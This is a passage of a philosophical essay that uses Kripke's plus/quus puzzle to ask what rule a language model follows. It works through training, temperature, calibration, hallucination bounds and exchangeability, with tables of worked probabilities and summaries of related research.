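A defender can also say that a practice of correction is more than a count of what most people say. People who call the cow a "horse" at night would take it back in daylight, and people who answer 5,000 would change their minds after writing out the columns. Barman and colleagues similarly describe Kripke's answer as the idea that the correct way of going on is the one that survives a community's practice of correction. Boghossian responds that this selects some of the community's dispositions as the ones that count,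 so we still need a principle for selecting them. The appeal to correction also removes the reason for involving a community, since one person can come back in daylight alone. Blackburn adds that a community, like an individual, can do only finitely many sums. Its checks therefore fit both addition and a function that differs from addition on numbers too large for anyone to use.

Brandom rejects the assumption that the community ultimately decides what is correct. In *Making It Explicit*, each scorekeeper distinguishes what others take to be correct from what is correct, and can do so even when the others are in the majority. One person who answers 4,100 may therefore be right when everyone else is wrong. Claudine Verheggen, as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defends a related position. She holds that people become aware that they might be mistaken only by dealing with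 someone else and with a world they share, but she does not equate correctness with agreement.

Brandom's and Verheggen's versions of the practice view avoid Boghossian's objection, which applies only to views that equate correctness with what the community is disposed to say. They are the most defensible versions, but they explain less than the original was meant to, because they use the notion of correctness throughout and do not try to explain it in terms of reactions that are neither correct nor incorrect.

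### Training as correction

Training seems to bring correction inside the model, since in its later stages human raters or programs mark the model's answers.

Suppose a program gives 125 a mark of 1 and every other answer a mark of 0, so our model's average mark is 0.90. In the simplest method, the average change to an answer's raw score is proportional to:

probability of the answer × (its mark − the average mark)

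In the first stage of training, the model processes a text that contains the correct sum. Each answer's score then changes in proportion to its probability in the text (1 for 125 and 0 for the others) minus the probability the model assigns it.

| Answer | Change from marks | Change from reading the correct sum |
|---|---|---|
| 125 | 0.90 × (1 − 0.90) = +0.090 | 1 − 0.90 = +0.10 |
| 115 | 0.07 × (0 − 0.90) = −0.063 | 0 − 0.07 = −0.07 |
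| 5 | 0.03 × (0 − 0.90) = −0.027 | 0 − 0.03 = −0.03 |

Each change from marks is exactly nine-tenths of the change beside it, so for a question with one right answer, marking the model's attempts and showing it the answer push its scores in the same direction. Nobody could tell from the new probabilities whether anyone had ever marked the model wrong. If someone set the program to reward 115 instead, the same formula would raise the score of 115. The method works the same way whether the rewarded answer is right or wrong, so whether it counts as correction has to depend on the people who choose the marks.

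Training on raters' marks can also teach the model errors that the raters share. If most of them overlook a missing carry in a long sum, training will favour the wrong answer, and hiring more raters like them won't help. Developers can replace the raters with a program that computes the sum, but if a bug made it mark 115 as correct, they would repair it. So they don't treat the program's marks as the final standard either.

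Training can change not only how often the model gives each answer but also what it does when someone challenges an answer. Blackburn notes that a calculator can also be disposed to withdraw an answer and substitute another. Like Jackman, he thinks that such further dispositions might help to settle which function someone means. A model that prints 115, but replaces it with 125 when a user asks about the carry, has a disposition of this kind. The model's distribution includes this disposition too, as probabilities for what follows a challenge, though it can't be inferred from the probabilities of the first answer.

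This is the best case for saying that correction can enter a distribution. It requires the model to respond to the reason for the correction, because a model that also gave up 125 whenever a user insisted on 115 would have learned to defer to people rather than to check sums. Even then, Blackburn thinks dispositions can at most supply standards for choosing which function someone means, and don't explain what it is to be faithful to a rule.

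Correction also stops sooner for a model than for a person. Barman and colleagues contrast speakers, whom other people continually hold to a rule, with a model under test, which is only compared with a benchmark, a set of cases whose judgments are already recorded. The contrast is weaker in conversation, because a user's correction becomes part of the text the model reads and so changes its next answers. But the weights normally stay the same, so unless the service stores the correction, the probability of 115 returns to its old value in the next conversation.

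## What temperature and calibration show about the probabilities

A user can make the answer 115 rarer without correcting the model, by lowering the temperature. The decoder divides every token's raw score by the temperature, T, before softmax turns the scores into probabilities. This has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling so that the total is 1:

probability at temperature T = p^(1/T) ÷ sum of p^(1/T) over all tokens

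Here p is the token's probability at a temperature of 1, where the formula changes nothing. At T = 0.5 the power is 2, so 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03 become 0.81, 0.0049 and 0.0009 before rescaling. At T = 2 the power is one half, so we take square roots instead. If we consider only the three answers to 68 + 57, the results are:

| Temperature | 125 | 115 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
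| 0.5 | 0.993 | 0.006 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.19 | 0.12 |

Temperature never changes how the tokens rank by probability, because raising the probabilities to a positive power keeps the larger ones larger. So 125 is the most probable token at every temperature.

When an answer takes several steps, however, temperature can change which final answer is most probable. Suppose a model can begin its working in three ways. One beginning has a probability of 0.4 and always leads to 115. The other two have probabilities of 0.3 each and always lead to 125. At T = 1, 125 is more probable, by 0.6 to 0.4. At T = 0.25, the first beginning has a probability of 0.61, so 115 is more probable. The change happens at about T = 0.42.

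Raising the temperature can also reverse which of two answers is more likely. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question in five steps, gets each step right with probability 0.9, and reaches the wrong answer if it makes any error. At T = 1 the model is right 59 percent of the time (0.9^5). At T = 2 it gets each step right with probability 0.75, so it is right only 24 percent of the time.

### Does temperature belong to the model?

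Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, treat temperature as external to the model because the user sets it, whereas the model's own confidence, if it has any, would be in its weights. To learn about the model from how often it gives each answer, we need a temperature that isn't arbitrary. They suggest the one used in training, normally 1. Training fits the model's scores to that temperature, which justifies the choice better than convenience would. A network trained at T = 2 would need scores twice as large to reach the same probabilities.

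The same network often runs at different temperatures. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (La Rosa, 2026) reports that the model Llama 3.1 8B has a default temperature of 0.6, while llama.cpp, a program for running such models, has a default of 0.8. Our model would answer 115 about 1.4 percent of the time at 0.6 and 3.9 percent of the time at 0.8. One could count the temperature as part of the system, especially when a company fixes it and users can't change it, but it would be odd to conclude that our model follows a different rule for addition in each program.

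Temperature matters most if the rule is the whole distribution, because every temperature gives a different distribution. Defenders of that view must either accept a new rule for every temperature or explain why one temperature is special, and their best candidate is the training temperature. If the rule is the most probable token, temperature makes no difference. But the more successful version of that view takes the rule to be the most probable final answer, which does depend on temperature.

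A fixed probability threshold can also permit different answers at different temperatures. A threshold of 0.10 permits only the answer 125 at T = 1 but all three answers at T = 2. A threshold based on raw scores can avoid this. La Rosa describes a decoder that keeps every token whose score is within a set number of standard deviations of the highest score. It keeps the same tokens at every temperature, but somebody still has to choose the number of standard deviations.

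On the mechanism view, temperature is part of how the model is used, because the decoder applies it after the network has computed its scores. It can affect later scores only by changing the text that the network reads next. On the practice view, 115 is wrong at every temperature, though if an accountant sets the temperature to 2 and gets a wrong total, we might reasonably blame the accountant.

### Accuracy and errors at different temperatures

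The table of answers to 68 + 57 leaves out the rest of the vocabulary, which matters at high temperatures. Suppose 50,000 other tokens each have a probability of one in a billion at T = 1. Their combined probability is 0.005 percent at T = 1, about 0.5 percent at T = 1.3 and 53 percent at T = 2. If every step of a 400-token answer has these probabilities, the chance of drawing none of these tokens is 98 percent at T = 1 but only 12 percent at T = 1.3.

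La Rosa tested 13 fairly small open models at temperatures of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3 and found a collapse of this kind in some but not others. The models answered 50 school mathematics problems and 50 multiple-choice questions on a range of subjects. On the multiple-choice questions, six models lost between 17 and 38 percentage points of accuracy between 0.7 and 1.3, while the other seven lost at most 10.

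In the six models, the share of responses that stated a wrong answer stayed flat or fell, while the share that hit the length limit or never gave an answer rose by 26 to 78 percentage points. In three of the six, the responses that finished at temperature 1.3 were about as accurate as greedy responses to the same questions. Trimming improbable tokens restored almost all the lost accuracy.

The kinds of error in mathematics change in a similar way. *LEMMA* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to classify the errors of several models on competition problems. Under greedy decoding, the models mostly misread the question, used the wrong formula or miscalculated. At higher temperatures, one of them, a Llama 3 model, also wrote nonsense, which was generally absent under greedy decoding. In long answers, then, many of the extra errors at high temperatures come from extremely improbable tokens,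 not from mistakes like 115 that were already fairly probable.

Changing the temperature between 0 and 1 often makes little difference to accuracy. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) compared T = 0 with T = 1 for four recent open models on 1,094 questions. The share of questions on which a model recalled everything asked for changed by less than half a percentage point. *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026) reports more varied results on engineering problems. Two Gemma 4 models were insensitive to temperature, but the others did worse at higher temperatures when they answered without written reasoning. The largest drop was from 54 percent at T = 0 to 42 percent at T = 1.

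*From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness* (2025) found that accuracy fell steadily as temperature rose, and that small models sometimes lost more than 60 percent of their accuracy. But the experiment used only questions that each model had already answered correctly, so it could not detect wrong answers that became right.

The largest of these studies, *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026), tested 35 open models on questions about documents. T = 0 gave the best overall accuracy in 60 percent of the combinations of model, document length and hardware. With the shortest documents, accuracy at the best and worst temperatures typically differed by about 2 points. T = 0 also made endless loops more common. With long documents, one Llama model failed to finish 14 percent of its responses at T = 0 but only 2 percent at T = 1.

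In these experiments, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 did not remove most of the wrong answers. It should have if most of them were unlucky draws from a model whose most probable answer was right. A correct rule plus sampling noise therefore fits only some of the models' errors.

### Two meanings of calibration

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70 percent of the days for which they forecast a 70 percent chance of rain. A language model's probabilities can be calibrated in two different senses:

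- They match the text if continuations with a probability of 0.7 occur 70 percent of the time in text like the training text.
- They match the truth if answers with a probability of 0.7 are right 70 percent of the time.

The two agree if every answer in the text is right, but otherwise they can conflict. Suppose 3 percent of the sums in the training text are wrong. A model that matches the text perfectly will then get 3 percent of its sums wrong at T = 1. Whether greedy decoding avoids these errors depends on how they are spread:

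| Errors in the text | Errors at T = 1 | Errors under greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|
| On every sum, 3% of writers make a mistake | 3% | None |
| On 3% of sums, all writers make the same mistake | 3% | 3% |

Both models match their training text perfectly, but neither is calibrated against the truth. In the first case, the model gives each correct sum a probability of 0.97 although its most probable answer is always right, so it is underconfident. In the second case, the model gives each of its answers a probability of 1 but is right only 97 percent of the time, so it is overconfident.

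Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) studied the first case in *Transcendence*. Suppose a model learns perfectly from a single expert who usually gives the best answer but sometimes answers at random. At T = 1, the model is exactly as good as the expert because it copies the random answers too. They proved that at a low enough temperature it is better than the expert. With several equally represented experts, a model that matches their average can't beat the best of them at T = 1, but it may at a lower temperature.

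Zhang and colleagues tested this with chess. They trained one model only on games by players rated up to 1000 and another only on games by players rated up to 1300, and both models reached a rating of about 1500 at a temperature close to zero. A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not surpass those players, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to a lack of diversity in its training games. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) states more generally that low temperatures remove the experts' errors only if those errors are uncorrelated.

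This is good evidence that the most probable output is more than a record of what people usually do. The first two models' best moves were better than their teachers' play because they won more games, but that standard comes from chess. If the players had shared a bad habit, lowering the temperature would have made the models repeat it more reliably.

### Mistakes that many writers share

Grammar may provide an example of shared mistakes. In *M-GATE*, Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026) asked 53 models whether sentences in 30 languages contained an error. Professional linguists wrote the sentences, half of which contained one. One published example is a Finnish sentence that uses "Thaimaaseen" for "to Thailand" instead of the standard form, "Thaimaahan".

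The models tended to accept incorrect sentences. They reported an error in 45 percent of the sentences, and the average model caught only 44 percent of the errors. Burkert and colleagues think this is partly because many of the sentences contain mistakes that native speakers often make. Such mistakes are common in training text, so a model may have learned how people write a language rather than what its official standard requires.

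This is a plausible explanation, but testing it would require counting how often each mistake occurs in the training text. The results also make the problem look worse than it is, because the linguists chose sentences that at least two of five models had already gotten wrong. On sentences chosen without this condition, the models did much better. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.36 on the difficult sentences and 0.94 on the others.

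Burkert and colleagues ran their main tests at T = 0 wherever a model allowed it, so unlucky draws can't explain most of these errors. They also compared T = 0 with the default temperature in five models, and accuracy on grammar was practically the same in four. Individual answers were less stable than the averages. When a model judged the same 100 sentences three times at its default temperature, the accuracy of its best and worst runs typically differed by 22 percentage points, about twice what Burkert and colleagues expected from chance.

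Many Finns write "Thaimaaseen", but the linguists counted it as a mistake because they relied on the authorities that set the standard for each language. They left out forms that those authorities had come to accept. An authority could therefore make a mistake correct by changing its ruling, without any change in a model's probabilities. This supports the practice view of the official standard. Someone who thinks that grammar is whatever native speakers regularly do could reply that the models' boundary was right and the authorities were wrong.

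### Why a calibrated model must make some errors

Errors can arise even if the training text contains none. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove this by turning a model into a classifier. They divide a finite set of plausible texts into valid ones, V, and errors, E, and write |V| and |E| for the number of texts in each group. The classifier accepts a text as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1 ÷ |E|. Half of the test cases are valid texts, which appear as often as they do in the training distribution, and the other half are errors drawn evenly from E. The result is:

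error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V| ÷ |E| − δ

The error rate is the total probability the model assigns to errors, which is how often it errs when sampled at T = 1. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration to the text as the difference between the total probability the model assigns to texts above the threshold and how often those texts occur in the training distribution.

The proof adds up the classifier's two kinds of mistake:

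1. It accepts some errors. Each of these has a probability above 1 ÷ |E|, so the share of errors it accepts is no larger than the total probability that the model gives them.
2. It rejects some valid texts. These are the only texts below the threshold that occur in the training distribution, so their share is at most the model's total probability below the threshold, plus δ. That total consists of the probability of the remaining errors and the probability of some valid texts, which is at most |V| ÷ |E|.
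3. The two shares add up to twice the misclassification rate. The limits in the first two steps add up to the error rate plus |V| ÷ |E| plus δ. Rearranging gives the result.

The bound can be very strong. Suppose a model has no information about someone's birthday and gives each of 365 dates the same probability. It will be wrong 364 times in 365. As a classifier, it rejects every date because 1/365 is below the threshold of 1/364, so it misclassifies the valid half of the test cases. Here δ is zero, so the bound is 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7 percent, almost exactly the true error rate.

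The argument assumes that the training text has no errors and that the set of plausible texts is finite. Its conclusion that a model must err holds only if δ is small. Kalai and colleagues expect δ to be small after the first stage of training. If the model gave too much probability to the texts above the threshold, scaling down all their probabilities would lower its training penalty, and training would probably make such a simple improvement. Kalai and colleagues also expect errors in the training text to raise the error rate further.

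For arbitrary facts like birthdays, a calibrated model's error rate should be at least roughly the share of facts that appear only once in the training data. If 20 percent of the birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20 percent wrong. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) presents an earlier version of this argument. Lowering the temperature wouldn't help a model that has no information about a birthday, because the model would settle on one date, which would almost certainly be wrong.

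Addition is different because it has a pattern that a model can learn. A model that gave every correct sum a probability of almost 1 would match an error-free text and make almost no mistakes. For our model's answers to 68 + 57, with one valid answer and two errors, the classifier makes no mistakes and δ is 0.10. The bound is then 0 − 0.5 − 0.1 = −0.6, so it doesn't require any errors, and the model's wrong answers need another explanation. The model may have copied errors from its training text or may be poorly suited to the task, two causes that Kalai and colleagues discuss.

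They also reject the claim that all language models must make things up. A system could answer a fixed list of questions from a database, use a calculator for sums and say "I don't know" to everything else. It would make no errors, but its probabilities would be very different from those of ordinary text. The errors therefore come from the aim of matching ordinary text, not from the use of probabilities. The theorem takes the division into valid texts and errors as given, so it can explain why a model produces errors without explaining why they count as errors.

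### Calibration over meanings and after further training

A model's probabilities are easier to compare with the truth if we group answers that mean the same thing. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 answers to each question at T = 1 and grouped them by meaning, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as the same answer. The model's confidence is the share of answers in the largest group. The model is calibrated if its most common answer is right as often as its confidence implies, for example on 70 percent of the questions where its confidence is 70 percent.

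In more than 650 experiments on trivia and mathematics questions, models with only the first stage of training were nearly always well calibrated when they answered directly. Nakkiran and colleagues explain this in much the same way as Kalai and colleagues explain a small δ. If a model were 70 percent confident but right only 60 percent of the time, it could lower its training penalty by making its most common answer less probable. To do this, it must be able to predict, before it starts writing, which answer it will give.

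Written reasoning makes that prediction difficult, and on mathematics problems it made calibration much worse. On school mathematics, the most common answer from a model with only the first stage of training was almost always right, but it made up well under 100 percent of the samples. Here the most common answer is a much better guide to what the model can work out than the proportions are. This suggests that, at least in mathematics, the most probable final answer is a better candidate for the rule than the whole distribution.

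Later training often makes models overconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one Mistral model. The original and a version trained on example responses were fairly well calibrated, but a version further trained on people's preferences between responses was much less so. Kalai and colleagues report a similar result from OpenAI for GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

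Rewards could have this effect because a model is right most often when it always gives the most likely answer. Suppose the evidence gives one answer a 60 percent chance of being right and another a 40 percent chance. A model that gives the answers in those proportions is right 52 percent of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). If it always gives the first answer, it is right 60 percent of the time. Rewarding correct answers therefore pushes the probability of the first answer towards 1, much as lowering the temperature does, but it does so by changing the weights.

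Training with rewards weakens the case for T = 1 as the setting that reveals a model's own distribution. After the first stage of training, the probabilities at T = 1 are estimates of what comes next in a text. Reward training changes what they measure, so that they partly reflect a policy for earning high rewards, even though T = 1 may still be the setting used in training.

### Degrees of belief or frequencies?

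Even if answers with a probability of 0.90 are right 90 percent of the time, 0.90 may not be the model's credence, or degree of belief. Keeling and Street argue that scientists who attribute credences to models generally mean this literally. They find it plausible that models have credences, but think the evidence is inconclusive. They also doubt that current methods would measure credences correctly even if models had them.

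One way to measure a model's confidence in an answer is to ask the same question many times and count how often that answer comes up. Keeling and Street think this could work at temperature 1 without trimming the distribution, but that nobody has explained why a model's confidence should show up as a frequency. People's confidence doesn't, since someone who is 90 percent sure that 68 + 57 is 125 will normally answer 125 every time, not nine times in ten.

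Another method is to ask "Is 68 + 57 equal to 125?" and look at the probability of "Yes". Suppose the model gives 0.70 to "Yes", 0.08 to "Sure", 0.08 to "No", 0.12 to "Probably" and 0.02 to irrelevant words. Keeling and Street consider three ways to turn such numbers into a credence:

| Method | Credence | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Use only "Yes" | 0.70 | "Sure" means the same thing |
| Add "Yes" and "Sure" | 0.78 | Agreement and disagreement don't add up to 1 |
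| Divide this by the total for "Yes", "Sure" and "No" | 0.91 | It ignores "Probably", which also expresses an attitude |

Even if we solved these problems, rewording the question could change the probabilities. We would then need a reason to prefer one wording.

A token's probability may also reflect what people are likely to write instead of uncertainty about the sum. A teacher can be certain that 68 + 57 is 125 and still expect 7 percent of the class to write 115. Our model's 0.07 could likewise be an accurate estimate of how often people write 115, with no uncertainty about what addition requires. If so, it should fall when the text appears to come from an accountant and rise when it appears to come from a careless pupil, whereas uncertainty about the sum should not depend on the writer.

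The first stage of training rewards a model for predicting what writers will write, so if the model has had no further training, its probability on 115 is more naturally read as an expectation about writers. For a chatbot trained to give correct answers, doubt about the answer better explains the probability that remains on 115. Neither reading covers everything. Sivaprasad and colleagues found that a model's outputs can also drift towards what it treats as ideal.

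If the probabilities are beliefs about what the rule requires, the distribution can't also be the rule, because a belief needs something else to make it right or wrong. The 0.90 would measure only how confident the model is that addition requires 125.

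## How to tell one rule with slips from a mixture of regularities

When our model answers 5 to 68 + 57, it may be following the addition rule and have slipped, or its behaviour may be a mixture of plus and quus. To tell which, we need more answers, and it matters which ones we collect.

### Three systems with the same score

Three hypothetical systems answer only sums in which at least one number is 57 or more, so plus and quus always disagree. Each system gets 90 percent right.

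- The random-slip system adds, but each answer has its own 10 percent chance of being wrong.
- The fixed-error system always gets 90 percent of the sums right and always gets the other 10 percent wrong.
- The switching system adds in 90 percent of its conversations and follows quus from start to finish in the rest.

If we ask each system one randomly chosen sum in each of a thousand conversations, all three will give about 100 wrong answers. Other tests separate them:

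| Test | Random-slip | Fixed-error | Switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sum: wrong | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| The same sum in two fresh conversations: both wrong | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Two different sums in one conversation: both wrong | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Twenty different sums in one conversation: all right | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.90 |

The random-slip system's errors are independent, so two given answers are both wrong with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and twenty answers are all right with probability 0.9^20, or about 0.12. With the fixed-error system, chance affects only which sums we pick. We pick a bad sum with probability 0.10, and the system then gets it wrong every time we ask. If we pick two different sums, both are bad with probability about 0.01. With the switching system, chance determines which function is used for a whole conversation. The answers in that conversation are all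 wrong if the function is quus and otherwise all right.

All three systems average two wrong answers in a conversation of twenty sums, but the switching system always gets either none or all twenty wrong. Thirty conversations with the switching system have about a 96 percent chance of including at least one that follows quus. One is enough to distinguish it from the random-slip system, which would get all twenty sums wrong only once in 10²⁰ conversations.

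Suppose we could read each system's exact probabilities for the first answer in a conversation. We could identify the fixed-error system, because its probability of a wrong answer is 0 for some sums and 1 for others. The random-slip and switching systems would both have a 0.10 probability of a wrong answer for every sum, so even a complete list of these distributions would not distinguish them. We could distinguish them using the joint distribution, which gives the probability of each *combination* of answers. A language model also has a joint distribution, since it assigns probabilities to a second answer given the text of the first.

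### De Finetti's theorem

A theorem by the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti explains what the extra answers add. It applies to infinite sequences that are exchangeable, which means that reordering the items doesn't change the probability. In an exchangeable sequence of answers, "wrong, right, right" is exactly as probable as "right, right, wrong". The theorem states that every such sequence has the same probabilities as a procedure with two stages, which Orbanz and Roy (2013), in *Bayesian Models of Graphs, Arrays and Other Exchangeable Random Structures*, describe as follows:

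1. Draw a probability distribution at random.
2. Draw every item in the sequence independently from that distribution.

If we record only whether each answer is right or wrong, the distribution in the first stage is just an error rate, q. The probability of a run of errors is then:

probability that k answers are all wrong = the average of q^k

The probability that a single answer is wrong is the average of the error rate q, which is 0.10 for both the random-slip and the switching system. The probability that two answers from the same conversation are both wrong is the average of q². This is 0.01 for the random-slip system, where q is always 0.10, and 0.10 for the switching system, where q is 1 in a tenth of conversations and 0 in the rest. Longer runs give the averages of higher powers of q, and together these averages determine how often each error rate occurs. Fortini and Petrone (2024)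 note in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* that any exchangeable sequence has only one such distribution of error rates.

Mild mixtures are much harder to detect. If half of a system's conversations have an error rate of 5 percent and half have 15 percent, two answers from the same conversation are both wrong with probability 0.0125, compared with 0.01 for independent slips. We would need more than 6,000 pairs of answers for this difference to reach two standard deviations.

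The theorem also doesn't cover every system. Gemma 4 produced exactly five of each letter in every run of ten, which no mixture of independent draws would do, because some runs would contain six of one letter. Order can also matter, for instance if errors make further errors more likely as a conversation goes on.

The fixed-error system shows up only when we repeat a sum across conversations, so we need a result about tables. Let each row be a conversation and each column a sum, with "right" or "wrong" in each cell. Orbanz and Roy explain the Aldous–Hoover theorem, which extends de Finetti's result to infinite tables whose rows and columns we can reorder without changing the probabilities. We can generate any such table by giving a random number between 0 and 1 to each row, each column and each cell, then applying one function (which may itself be random) to the three numbers that belong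 to a cell. Our three systems are the simplest cases:

| System | A cell is wrong if |
|---|---|
| Random-slip | the cell's own number is below 0.1 |
| Fixed-error | the column's number is below 0.1 |
| Switching | the row's number is below 0.1 |

A real system may depend on all three numbers. To measure how much each contributes, we have to ask many sums in each conversation and repeat the same sums across many conversations.

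### A choice made as the text unfolds

De Finetti's theorem doesn't imply that the switching system picks plus or quus before the first question, although its two stages make it sound that way. Fortini and Petrone give the example of drawing balls from an urn that contains an unknown mix of two colours. The draws have the same probabilities as if someone had first picked the mix at random, even though the mix was there all along. They use exchangeability to describe the observer's information, not the mechanism that produces the data.

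A system could match the switching system's joint distribution without choosing a function in advance. It would use quus for the first sum with probability 0.10, then read its own answer and continue with whichever function fits that answer.

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, use the game of twenty questions to describe chatbots this way. A user asks the chatbot to think of an object, then tries to guess it by asking yes-or-no questions. A person would normally choose an object and stick to it. The chatbot instead gives answers consistent with its earlier ones, and each answer narrows the set of objects that still fit. If the user gives up, the chatbot names one of these objects. When the user regenerates that reply, the chatbot sometimes names a different object that fits all the same answers, which could not happen if it had settled on one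 at the start. *Demystifying the oracle* (2026) compares this to physicist John Archibald Wheeler's "surprise version" of the game, in which nobody chooses an object beforehand.

Shanahan and colleagues add that a chatbot could easily commit to an object by recording it in a hidden monologue. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, found the same contrast in two open models. Their "secret" choices among ten options were spread across all ten until a choice was in the text. After that, the models kept to it about 99 percent of the time.

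We should expect this, because the network computes the same scores whenever the text is the same. If two conversations open with the same words but one goes on to follow plus and the other quus, the difference must come from a random draw or from text we haven't noticed, such as a hidden instruction. We can find out which by regenerating the first answer in the quus conversation. If there is a hidden instruction to follow quus, the answer will be 5 again. If the draw made the difference, it will be 125 nine times out of ten.

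If the draw made the difference, it is unclear whether to call the first 5 a slip that the system then imitated or the first application of quus. Later 5s in that conversation continue a pattern already in the text, but when the system gave the first one, the system had no more connection with quus than in the conversations where it went on to add. The joint distribution is the same under either description.

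### What the wrong answers are and where they fall

So far we have recorded only whether answers are right or wrong. Their content is evidence too:

| Sum | Addition | Forgetting the carry | Quus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68 + 57 | 125 | 115 | 5 |
| 62 + 53 | 115 | 115 | 5 |
| 38 + 25 | 63 | 53 | 63 |
| 31 + 24 | 55 | 55 | 55 |

Suppose a random slip is equally likely to be any of 200 wrong answers. Then an answer of 5 to 68 + 57 is 200 times as probable if the system is following quus as if it has slipped. Three such answers to different sums in one conversation favour quus by a factor of 200³, or eight million, which would outweigh a strong initial belief that no system follows quus. An answer of 115 counts against quus altogether, because quus requires 5 for this sum.

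Education researchers have long interpreted pupils' mistakes this way. *MalruleLib* (2026) traces the approach to Brown and Burton's 1978 work on BUGGY, which treated many wrong answers as the results of coherent procedures that differ slightly from the correct one. For example, some pupils think that 0.29 is greater than 0.3 because 29 is greater than 3. Researchers who know the faulty procedure can also predict when such a pupil will be right, as when comparing 0.45 with 0.3. Researchers have begun to sort language models' errors too, as *AI-rithmetic* (2026) does with misaligned digits and faulty carries.

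The content of the errors also helps with a case that the joint distribution leaves open. Suppose someone is drunk one evening in ten and gets every sum wrong on those evenings. The pattern of right and wrong answers is the same as the switching system's, but we wouldn't say this person follows a different rule when drunk. Scattered wrong answers look like a burst of slips, but if every one is the answer that quus requires, a second regularity is a much better explanation.

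Errors may also depend on something that the rule ignores. Addition treats 57 no differently from 56, so if errors begin abruptly at 57, something other than addition is affecting the answers. A system that never carries to the tens and one that follows quus also go wrong on different sums. The first is wrong on 38 + 25 but right on 62 + 53, and the second is the reverse. Exactly one of them is wrong on 4,933 of the 10,000 ordered pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, so questions that distinguish them are easy to find. A system that prints 5 when something fails will sometimes do so for 31 + 24 as well, where quus gives 55.

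However, slips are not always evenly spread. Long sums and sums with carries are harder for people, so we would expect extra errors there from someone who is trying to add. Extra errors when the user's name begins with M would be much more suspicious. But what makes a sum hard depends on the method. Carrying is part of the school method of addition, not of the function itself, and a network that adds by combining a rough estimate with a last digit may make more errors on different sums. So we may need to know something about the mechanism before we can tell which features should be irrelevant.

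### The same problem in research on preferences

Psychologists faced this problem when they asked whether people's preferences are transitive. If they are, someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. In 1969 Amos Tversky argued that some people systematically violate transitivity when they choose between gambles. But people often choose differently when they face the same pair again, so researchers had to decide whether the variation came from errors or from changing preferences.

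Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, defend a mixture model, which they introduce with a student called Jim. Jim repeatedly offers an adviser a choice between two of three meeting places. The adviser chooses the alumni centre over the library two-thirds of the time, the library over the coffee shop two-thirds of the time, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre two-thirds of the time. This looks like a circle. In fact the adviser always picks the nearer place, but teaches in a different building on each of three days:

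| Day | Order of preference |
|---|---|
| Monday | Alumni centre, library, coffee shop |
| Wednesday | Library, coffee shop, alumni centre |
| Friday | Coffee shop, alumni centre, library |

Each day's order is transitive. If we assumed one fixed order plus random errors, we would wrongly conclude that the adviser's preferences were circular.

The mixture model can still fail. Suppose another adviser chooses A over B 90 percent of the time and B over C 90 percent of the time. Any transitive order that puts C above A must also put B above A or C above B. Each of those happens at most 10 percent of the time, so C can beat A at most 20 percent of the time. If the adviser chooses C over A 30 percent of the time, no mixture of transitive orders fits. When Regenwetter and colleagues applied this test to many sets of data from people and animals, violations were no more common than chance would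 produce. They also criticise models that treat the variation as error, because some people choose each option about half the time, and an error rate close to 50 percent is an unsatisfying explanation.

Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, objects that this test uses only the overall proportions of choices. Birnbaum invents two people who each make all three choices in 100 rounds:

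| Choices in each round | A over B | B over C | C over A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always transitive, in one of three orders | 66% | 67% | 67% |
| Always circular, in one of two directions | 66% | 66% | 66% |

The proportions are almost identical, although one person's answers are never circular and the other's always are. To tell them apart, we need to know which answers occurred together, as with our three systems.

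Birnbaum prefers what psychologists call a true-and-error model. Within a block of questions a person has fixed true preferences, and each answer has an independent chance of error. True preferences may change between blocks. To estimate the error rate, the experimenter asks the same question twice in a block. If p is the probability that the person truly prefers a safe gamble to a risky one, and e is the error rate:

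probability of choosing the safe gamble twice = p(1 − e)² + (1 − p)e²

probability of giving two different answers = 2e(1 − e)

If people change their answer 18 percent of the time, e is 0.10, because 2 × 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.18. If we treat addition as the "true" state, the random-slip system has p = 1 and e = 0.10, and the switching system has p = 0.90 and e = 0.

Birnbaum tested the true-and-error model on 327 people who had answered each of ten questions twice. On one question, 106 people chose the risky gamble the first time and 115 the second time. If the two answers were independent, about 37 people should have chosen it both times (106 × 115 ÷ 327), but 75 did. With p = 0.72 and e = 0.12, the model predicts about 74. On all ten questions, the model fit acceptably and independence failed badly.

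This is strong evidence against treating all the answers as independent draws, but partly because different people like different gambles. Whether one person's preferences change is a separate question. Regenwetter and colleagues (2010), in *Testing Transitivity of Preferences on Two-Alternative Forced Choice Data*, had argued that a single person's repeated answers may be independent if unrelated questions separate them and prevent memory effects. Birnbaum replied that 15 of the 18 people in their experiment answered more similarly in rounds that were close together than in rounds far apart, which suggests that their preferences drifted. Cha, Choi and colleagues (2013), in *Reply*, disputed Birnbaum's later tests of independence, arguing that the tests' false-alarm rate was unknown and that their results did not replicate within the same person.

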